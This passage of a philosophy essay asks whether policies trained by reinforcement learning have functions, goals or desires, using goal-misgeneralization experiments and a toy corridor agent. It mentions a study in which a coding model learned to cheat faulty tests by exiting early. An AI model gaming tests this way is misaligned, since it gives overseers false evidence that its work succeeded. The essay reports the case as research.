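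Sober's distinction doesn't always settle what a network's function is. Langosco and colleagues also trained a network to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In the 102 trials where it could reach the gem without crossing the red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. During training, reaching something yellow had always been the same event as reaching a diagonal line, and that event triggered the reward. Both descriptions refer to the same cause, so the training history doesn't favor "find yellow things" over "find diagonal lines". The preference for yellow must come partly from the network's design or the way it learns.

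Even when training history determines a network's function, knowing that function may not help predict its behavior. Suppose the code had rewarded touching the wall instead of the coin. As long as the two always happened together, the finished network would have been the same, but by Sober's test its disposition would now be for reaching the wall. Etiological accounts allow identical things to differ in function, as Millikan's accidental double shows. But then we can't predict from the function what the network will do once the coin moves.

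Armstrong and colleagues ran into the same limit when they tried to correct the behavior. Their method compared images from the training levels with images from 50 new ones, without any new rewards, and produced two hypotheses about what had been rewarded, getting the coin and going right. A person could then choose between them by looking at an example of each. After that one choice and some further training, the network collected the coin in 71.70% of the levels. A version that hedged between the two hypotheses, without a person's help, collected it in 65.42%.

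The other remedy is to change the training history. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the network's behavior when the coin was moved. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for a network to handle coins placed anywhere. Running to the end no longer always earned the reward, so training could favor policies that responded to the coin.

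More varied training doesn't always have this effect so quickly. In another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a network trained with cheese always in the upper right corner still went there when the cheese was somewhere else. The researchers then trained networks with the cheese anywhere in a region around that corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the networks kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. In every case, the networks were rewarded for reaching the cheese. A training history can therefore show clearly which effect was selected, even when the network still relies on a shortcut that only roughly produces it.

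### What the designers wanted

In CoinRun, training selected for the same effect that the game's designers intended. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes collecting the coin as the goal of every level, and the reward code matches that description. It is therefore easy to confuse a function that comes from training with a purpose someone had in mind.

They differ when the reward goes to something the designers didn't want. Jose and Stastny deliberately used faulty coding tests so that their model would learn to cheat by exiting early and they could study the consequences. Suppose a software company used the same coding problems without noticing the faulty tests, hoping to get a model that writes working programs. The company could end up with the same model as Jose and Stastny.

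Exiting early would have the same function in both cases, because training reinforced it for getting a passing result from the grader. But it would serve the researchers' purpose and defeat the company's. Cummins noted in 1975 that the real functions of complex computers can differ from the intended ones, and so left designers' intentions out of the analysis. An etiological account of trained dispositions has the same reason to separate functions from designers' intentions.

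Millikan's idea of derived functions makes the separation less clear. If the model derives its function from the training program, that function depends on what the training program is for. The training program's general function is to raise whatever reward its users specify, which would make exiting early a success. But the company ran it to get working programs, and a function derived from that use would make exiting early a failure. The first reading fits better with what happened in training, because the company's hopes didn't affect any update once the tests were in place.

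The designers' purpose still matters for deciding what counts as a mistake. Langosco and colleagues say that choosing the yellow gem is an error only if the network was meant to collect lines. The training history can't supply that standard, because both descriptions fit it equally well. In the company's case, the training history supplies the wrong standard. A model that exits before the tests run is doing exactly what training reinforced, and it is defective only because the company wanted something else.

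## Whether a policy with no objective inside it has goals

Even if training gives a network's dispositions a function, the network may not have goals. A heart has a function, but we don't normally say it has a goal. The agent in the five-cell corridor looks up its moves in a table. If reinforcement learning filled in that table and it no longer changes, is getting food one of the agent's goals, even though nothing in the agent represents food?

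The literature on goals and desires contains four main answers. On the representation view, a system has a goal only if it represents the goal and uses that representation when it acts. On the history view, the right kind of training is enough for a system to have a goal. On the behavior view, a stable pattern in its current behavior is enough. On the learning view, whether a system wants something depends on the role that thing plays in the system's ongoing learning from reward.

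### Representing a goal and using it

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, borrows its definition from psychology. A goal is a cognitive representation of a future object, so behavior that depends on a goal is "proactive, not reactive". For use in machine learning, the survey turns this into a pair,

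g = (z_g, R_g)

where z_g is a compact description of the goal and R_g is a function that measures progress toward it. The table of moves contains neither. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that an agent must be able to model what would happen if it acted in one way or another. The planner in the corridor meets this condition when it works out both routes. A network that only stores a value for each action probably doesn't.

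The main argument for the representation view is that flexible behavior seems to need represented goals. Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (2026) reports a talk by the neuroscientist Amitai Shenhav on how a brain chooses among goals. A listener asked whether a learned circuit could do this without a part that weighs the goals. Shenhav replied that such a circuit would need a response prepared for every combination of environment and goal. That might work in Atari, but Shenhav doubted that it could handle real life, where even brushing your teeth involves several goals at once and interruptions nobody could have prepared for.

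This is a good reason to expect a capable agent in a varied world to represent goals, but a weaker reason to deny goals to an agent in a five-cell corridor, where preparing every response is easy.

An objection is that we don't hold people to this standard. A driver who brakes without thinking still brakes to avoid a collision. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that agents which only look up their actions can have intentions. "System 1" is psychologists' name for fast, automatic thinking, as opposed to slow deliberation, and courts have hardly distinguished between the two when deciding whether someone acted with intent.

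But the paper also points out that several decision processes may inform anything a person does, while a typical trained agent only looks up an action. The driver could decide not to brake, and heavily trained rats stop pressing the lever once the devalued food comes back. The driver and the rats have habits, but they also represent goals and can overrule those habits. Nothing in the table could overrule its entry for cell 3. So the objection succeeds against the claim that every purposeful act involves consulting a goal, but it doesn't establish that a system could have goals without ever representing any.

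In practice, it may be hard to know whether a network is like the table in the corridor. A network could learn to plan without being programmed to, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes, and the Sokoban network did. The table is a useful example because we can stipulate that it contains only moves.

### Learning where actions lead

Butlin gives the most developed version of the history view. An agent's activity can go well or badly by some standard that isn't arbitrary, unlike a glacier's, since there is nothing a glacier is supposed to do. A heart's activity can also go well or badly, because a heart has a function, but a heart is not an agent. Butlin concludes that functions and goals are different kinds of standard, which come from different kinds of history.

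Dretske's account of learned behavior counts a bird that learns to peck at red pellets as an agent, but it also counts AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Training gives AlexNet a pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas, and connects that pattern to the label "panda" because of the correlation. Butlin thinks AlexNet has the function of sorting pictures but isn't pursuing anything.

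In reinforcement learning, unlike in supervised learning, the system's output affects which input comes next, and the system learns from that next situation as well as from the reward. To do well, it has to learn how to reach situations where rewards are available.

Butlin's main example is Q-learning, a method that stores a value Q for each action a in each situation s. After every action, it adjusts the stored value in the direction of

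R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the best action there. In the corridor, suppose that all the values start at 0 and that each update removes the whole error. To match the numbers used so far, arriving at the food counts as a reward of 0.9.

On its first run, the agent goes left from cell 3. It gets no reward and arrives in cell 2, where no action has a value yet, so the stored value of going left from cell 3 stays at 0. It then goes left from cell 2 and reaches the food, and the value of that move rises to 0.9. On the second run, going left from cell 3 still brings no reward, but it now leads to a cell with a move worth 0.9, so its value rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The agent has learned to go left from cell 3 because of where that takes it, and a table of moves made from these values would contain "left" for that cell.

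Supervised learning would pair the input "cell 3" with the label "left" and adjust the network until it output "left". The training would be exactly the same if going left from cell 3 led into a pit.

Butlin therefore defines an agent by two conditions. Learning must be part of what makes the system respond selectively to its inputs, and this process must be "sensitive to instrumental value", meaning that it uses information about how outputs change later inputs and works to increase a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode. Only agents in this sense have goals. The heart doesn't meet this definition because selection for pumping involved no such process, only the retention of a part that had useful effects.

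A system can meet these conditions without representing where its actions lead. In Monte Carlo control, another method that Butlin discusses, the program records the total reward that followed each action and then favors actions with higher averages. The next situation affects learning only through the rewards that come later. The procedure that trained the Kangaroo network also appears to qualify, since later rewards strengthened earlier moves.

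The two-action policy from the earlier worked example does not qualify as an agent, although rewards shaped it. It faces a bandit problem, in which the system picks among options with different payoffs and its choice never changes the situation. Butlin thinks systems for such problems are generally not agents. A program that plans with a map supplied by its programmer isn't an agent either, because it has learned nothing.

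### Why freezing makes no difference

The history view can attribute a goal to a frozen network even though the network can no longer learn. Butlin prefers to start from actions, which are outputs with the right kind of cause. On this account, a network gradually becomes an agent as learning does more to explain its outputs, and it remains one after training because the same learning still explains them. Butlin also sees some attraction in defining agents by their capacity to learn in the right way. By that definition, an untrained network would be an agent from the start and would stop being one when its developers froze it.

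In reply to the representation view, Butlin also argues that an account based on what happens at the moment of acting has trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, a network that learned Atari games by Q-learning. Neither does much reasoning before it produces an output, yet they produce their outputs for very different reasons. A defender of the representation view could answer that DQN compares action values when it acts and AlexNet has nothing like them. Alternatively, the defender could accept that some reinforcement-trained networks have no more of a goal than AlexNet does.

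Whether the frozen table has a goal depends on the sense of "goal". Butlin says the account is not meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behavior to be goal-directed rather than habitual. The table can therefore have a goal in Butlin's sense and still fail every outcome devaluation test.

A later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023), allows for both by assuming that agency comes in several forms. Systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. Those that search forward with a model of their environment can do something more, which Butlin thinks we may reasonably call acting for reasons. The table could be an agent in the minimal sense, but it does no forward search.

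### Copies and language models

Suppose developers record the table's move in every cell and use supervised learning to train a second table on the recordings. The copy makes the same moves as the original, but by Butlin's account it is not an agent. The fact that going left leads to food explains the copy's moves only because it explains the recorded moves, and the copy's own learning was not sensitive to that fact.

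By the same reasoning, language models that have only learned to predict text are not agents. During training, such a model predicts the next word and is then given the actual one, so its predictions never affect its later input. When people use the model, each word it produces becomes part of its input. The model has never had a chance to learn to exploit this feedback, although the feedback makes it look as though it were working toward something. Butlin adds that a model that looked ahead at possible continuations only to predict the next word better would still not be an agent.

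Language models trained with reinforcement learning are a less clear case. If each word counts as an output, the model seems to meet Butlin's conditions, because its early words affect its later inputs and a reward for the whole answer strengthens early words for what they led to. If the whole answer counts as a single output, training on separate questions is a bandit problem and the model doesn't meet the conditions. Butlin treats whole sentences as the outputs of a translation system, which favors the second reading. A coding agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again meets the conditions on either reading if its training included such exchanges.

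The copy also raises a difficulty for the history view. Developers could instead reproduce the original table by copying its file. Most people would expect the file copy to have whatever goals the original had, and if it didn't, Butlin's account would be of little use for modern networks. But copying a file is no more sensitive to the consequences of actions than supervised training on recordings is. In both cases, learning from reward produced the dispositions, and a process that ignored rewards passed them on. One could reasonably reply that copying a file continues the same system while training builds a new one. But whether a policy has a goal would then depend on how one counts systems, even though the food and the rewards play the same role in both histories.

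### A pattern in what the system does

The best argument for the behavior view is that we usually attribute goals to people and animals without looking inside them or knowing how they learned. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can take an "intentional stance" toward a system, treating it as having beliefs and desires, and that this is justified when it helps us explain and predict what the system does. If "it wants the food" predicts the agent's moves in the corridor, that may be all there is to having a goal.

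*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) quantifies a version of this idea. The method works out how a system pursuing a certain outcome would tend to choose, then measures how much better this predicts the actual choices than random guessing does. Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to the left or to the right. If it always goes to the cheese, the hypothesis that it wants cheese predicts its move with near certainty, while guessing gives each move a probability of one half. The score is log 2, or about 0.69, the highest possible with two options. If the mouse always turns left and the cheese is on each side half the time, the hypothesis predicts no better than guessing and the score is 0.

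In the ordinary corridor, the table and the planner both get the highest score for wanting food. They also get the highest score for wanting to be at the left-hand end, because the food is always there.

Turner's definition of a reward optimizer also belongs here, since it depends only on the agent's choices and doesn't require the agent to represent reward or search for it. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* likewise applies legal and everyday tests of intent to agents that only look up actions. But it concedes that one has to judge their intent together with the environment in which they trained, so the judgment depends partly on their history.

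The usual objection to the behavior view is that it gives goals to everything. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of doing so. Similarly, a rock that rolls downhill can have the goal of rolling downhill. Research on inferring rewards from behavior faces a mathematical version of the problem. If every outcome earned a reward of 0, any behavior would be optimal.

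Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system meaningfully pursues a goal depends on a standard the observer must supply. They suggest that Dennett's appeal to usefulness could serve as one. Attributing a goal to the rock isn't useful, because "it will roll downhill" predicts its motion just as well. The standard gives a mixed result for the table. An observer who assumes the agent wants food can predict its moves without learning all the entries, as long as the food stays where it was and keeps its value. If the food becomes worthless, the observer will wrongly expect the agent to turn around. An observer who reads the entries can predict the agent's moves in both cases.

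A stricter version of the behavior view also considers what the system would do if things were different. Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it also guaranteed to cause that outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start it if the car were going to burn anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

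Suppose the agent in the corridor is told that food will also be waiting next to the water in cell 5. Going right would then be worth 1.5 × 0.81, or about 1.2, against 0.81 for going left. The planner turns right, so it had been going left for the food. The table still sends its agent left. Ward and colleagues give two definitions, one based on the agent's beliefs and values and one based only on behavior, and prove that they agree for an agent that would still choose well after the relevant changes. The table does not meet this condition, so on the behavior view it has the goal of getting food only if we count familiar situations and leave out the changes.

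### What drives learning

A further objection to the behavior view is that some dispositions don't seem to involve wanting anything. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) recounts the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across. He takes no pleasure in it and can give no reason for it. It seems wrong to say that he wants the radios to be on. The table's disposition to go left looks much the same.

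Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) offers a theory of desire that explains what such a policy lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Desire* (2009) summarizes it as the claim that an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive learning from reward. Schroeder argues from neuroscience that certain actions, feelings and thoughts we associate with desire have a common cause, a brain system that releases dopamine. The output of this system is a learning signal. If desire is whatever causes those actions, feelings and thoughts, then desire is this learning mechanism.

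In a later version of the theory, Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly describe Juan, a beginning dancer who steps back at the right moment and sees his partner smile. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, he wanted the smile, or what it stands for. Radioman doesn't count as wanting anything, because a disposition to turn on radios is not enough to make a playing radio a reward for him.

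A person doesn't have to be learning at every moment to have desires. Schroeder holds that people keep their desires while asleep, because their brains are still organized so that representing what they desire would help produce a reward signal. A network waiting for its next update is in a similar position, but one that its developers have frozen for good is not, because nothing it represents will change it.

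The learning view therefore implies that developers can remove a network's desires by switching off learning, without changing any of its moves. This is hard to accept for humans. If an injury left someone unable to learn from rewards, but she still went to the kitchen for water when she was thirsty and stopped when the tap was dry, we would say that she wanted water. The encyclopedia mentions the reverse problem, that a creature unable to move or feel could have desires if it could represent things and learn in the right way.

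Other critics question the step from reward to desire. A review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects to treating the technical and ordinary senses of "reward" as one. In the ordinary sense, a reward is something a person deserves or has consciously worked for, so a theory of reinforcement learning need not explain rewards in that sense. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, separates two roles that reward is supposed to play, updating what an agent values and being what the agent pursues. For example, someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, before learning anything from its taste or any other reward. De Font-Reaulx concludes that reward signals are evidence about what is valuable and are not themselves what people pursue.

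Pober also ties desire to the reward system, but to a different part of it. The system computes both the reward received now and the reward expected next. Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and is disgusted by the idea, tries them to be polite and loves them. If a desire is a readiness to treat something as a reward when it arrives, Marge seems to have wanted frog legs all along. Pober instead identifies desires with expected reward, which fits the order of events better. This version may also make it easier to attribute desires to frozen networks. Unlike a table of moves, a network that still computes the values 0.81 and 0.405 expects reward in some sense, though it can no longer correct its expectations.

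In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin considers a different question, which states in an AI system might evaluate things as good or bad, and reaches a related conclusion. A reward comes too late to be such an evaluation of the input that led to it. But the value network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, evaluates future positions and so affects which moves the program makes, without further rewards or learning. Butlin sees no reason to think that such states require ongoing training. As a contrast, Butlin describes someone who turns left at a junction because of past conditioning, which is almost exactly what the table's agent does in cell 3.

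### Six systems compared

The four views can be compared by applying them to the same six systems, all in the corridor:

| System | Representation view | History view | Behavior view | Learning view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen planner | Yes | Only if it learned by interacting with the corridor | Yes | No |
| Frozen table, filled in by reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Yes, in familiar situations | No |
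| Supervised copy of that table | No | No | Yes, in familiar situations | No |
| Identical table that arose by accident | No | No | Yes, in familiar situations | No |
| Table that is still learning from reward | No | Yes, more so as it learns | Yes, once its moves settle | Perhaps |
| Table retrained on water, then frozen | No | Yes, water | Yes, water, in familiar situations | No |

The history column follows Butlin, except that Butlin doesn't discuss retraining. The entry for the table that is still learning is "perhaps" because the answer depends on what counts as part of the system. For Schroeder, a system desires something only if representations of that thing drive its learning. In most training setups, the program that runs the game detects that the agent has reached the food and sends a number. If that program is part of the system, the system may want food. The table alone represents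 only the agent's position.

#### Identical weights

The accidental table is a simpler version of Millikan's accidental double. Philosophers usually call such a double Swampman, because in the standard story it forms in a swamp. Swampman talks, plans and looks for a drink, but Butlin accepts that it would not immediately be an agent. Many philosophers find this kind of conclusion unacceptable. According to *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, critics of historical theories of mental representation object that these theories deny Swampman any states with content. Some who share this worry still hold that representation depends on biological function, but they no longer define functions by past selection.

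The Swampman example is persuasive because Swampman would change his plans if the water turned out to be salty. A chance replica of the table would not adjust in this way, and few people would object to a theory that denied it a goal. A chance replica of the planner is a harder case for the history view, because it would compute that the food is worth 0.81, go left, and turn around if the food lost its value. The Swampman objection is therefore persuasive mainly for systems that already satisfy the representation view, and it gives little support to the claim that a table has goals because of its present behavior.

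Identical tables can also result from different training. Rewarding the agent for touching the wall next to the food would have produced the same table, as with the coin and the wall in CoinRun, but under the history view that table would have a different goal.

#### Retraining

Suppose that the developers of the original table make the food worthless, reward the agent for reaching the water, and continue training until it turns right in cell 3. Under the history view, it would be odd if food were still the goal. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 1994 that a trait's function depends on why selection maintained it recently, not why it first arose. By that standard, water is the relevant outcome for the table. Sripada argues in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* that the reward function sets an agent's aims, and that the agent can't revise this function through learning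 because learning needs a fixed standard of success. On this view, too, retraining gives the agent a new aim, which comes from outside it.

Retraining rarely replaces everything. Once the agent always turns right in cell 3, it no longer visits cell 2, where the table still contains "left". If someone puts the agent in cell 2, it will walk to the worthless food. That entry is vestigial, as the human appendix is often said to be. Butlin assigns goals to whole systems and functions to their features, so the agent's goal could be water even though one of its entries dates from when the goal was food.

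A recency requirement is also hard to apply once training stops changing the policy. *The Continuing Usefulness Account of Proper Function* criticizes theories like Godfrey-Smith's because selection may not have acted recently on a trait that no longer varies. A well-trained policy is often in this position, since its updates shrink toward zero once it always does what earns the reward. The alternative requires that selection favored the trait for an effect at some time, perhaps long ago, and that the trait has remained useful for that effect. A policy could then keep its function through the last stretch of training, when it barely changes.

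Suppose the developers stop rewarding food and start rewarding the wall beside it. The agent already goes left, which takes it to the wall, so the table doesn't change. Getting food no longer earns reward, and selection has never favored going left for reaching the wall, so on the continuing usefulness account going left would now have neither function. If the agent still occasionally tries other moves and training corrects them, the new reward does maintain the disposition. On a theory that counts such corrections, going left could now be for reaching the wall. For a network frozen long ago, "recent" can only mean the last part of its training.

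### Two meanings of "operative"

A goal can be operative by explaining why a system has its dispositions or by guiding the choice it makes now. Getting food explains the frozen table's dispositions, since it is part of the structuring cause of the move, but it does not guide the choice. When the language model looks for a cheap ticket to Vienna, finding the ticket guides its choice but does not explain why it has its dispositions.

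Much of the disagreement between the history view and the representation view disappears once we say which sense of "goal" we mean. Butlin doesn't claim that the food guides the table's choice, and a psychologist who calls the table's behavior habitual doesn't deny that food explains how the habit arose. The same distinction applies to the CoinRun network. Getting the coin explains why the network is disposed to run right, but when it acts, it tracks something closer to direction than to the coin.

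We can't combine the two senses by saying that the table has a standing goal of getting food. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standing desire is one that isn't doing anything at the moment, such as a wish for new skates that someone has had for months. But a standing desire can become active. Nora likes to try new teas, so a new tin catches her eye, and her desire would lead her to do different things in different kitchens. The table has no standing goal in this sense, because there is no situation in which the food would begin to guide its choice.

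Even with this distinction, the history view and the representation view disagree about whether a goal that explains the dispositions belongs to the network. If the food moves to the right and the agent goes left, Butlin can say that the agent has failed by its own standard. Someone who holds the representation view can say that it has failed only by the standard of the people who trained it. Butlin's standard comes from the rewards the network actually received, not simply from what the designers hoped for. But nothing in the frozen table detects the failure or would respond to it, so the network has this goal only in a thin sense.

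The supervised copy poses a problem within the history view. Past rewards help explain the copy's moves as well as the original's, though the explanation for the copy has one more step. Butlin's position requires that the route from reward to disposition matter, and choosing between the two senses of "operative" doesn't settle whether it does.

There is also a real dispute about planners. Someone who accepts the representation view would say that a frozen planner whose programmer supplied its map is pursuing the food, because the value of the food guides each move. Butlin can grant that the planner is goal-directed in the psychologist's sense while denying that it is an agent, and Schroeder's theory implies that it wants nothing. They could all agree on every fact about how the planner works and what it will do next. They disagree about whether guidance by a represented outcome is enough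 for agency or desire, or whether the system must also have learned, or still be learning, from the results of its actions.
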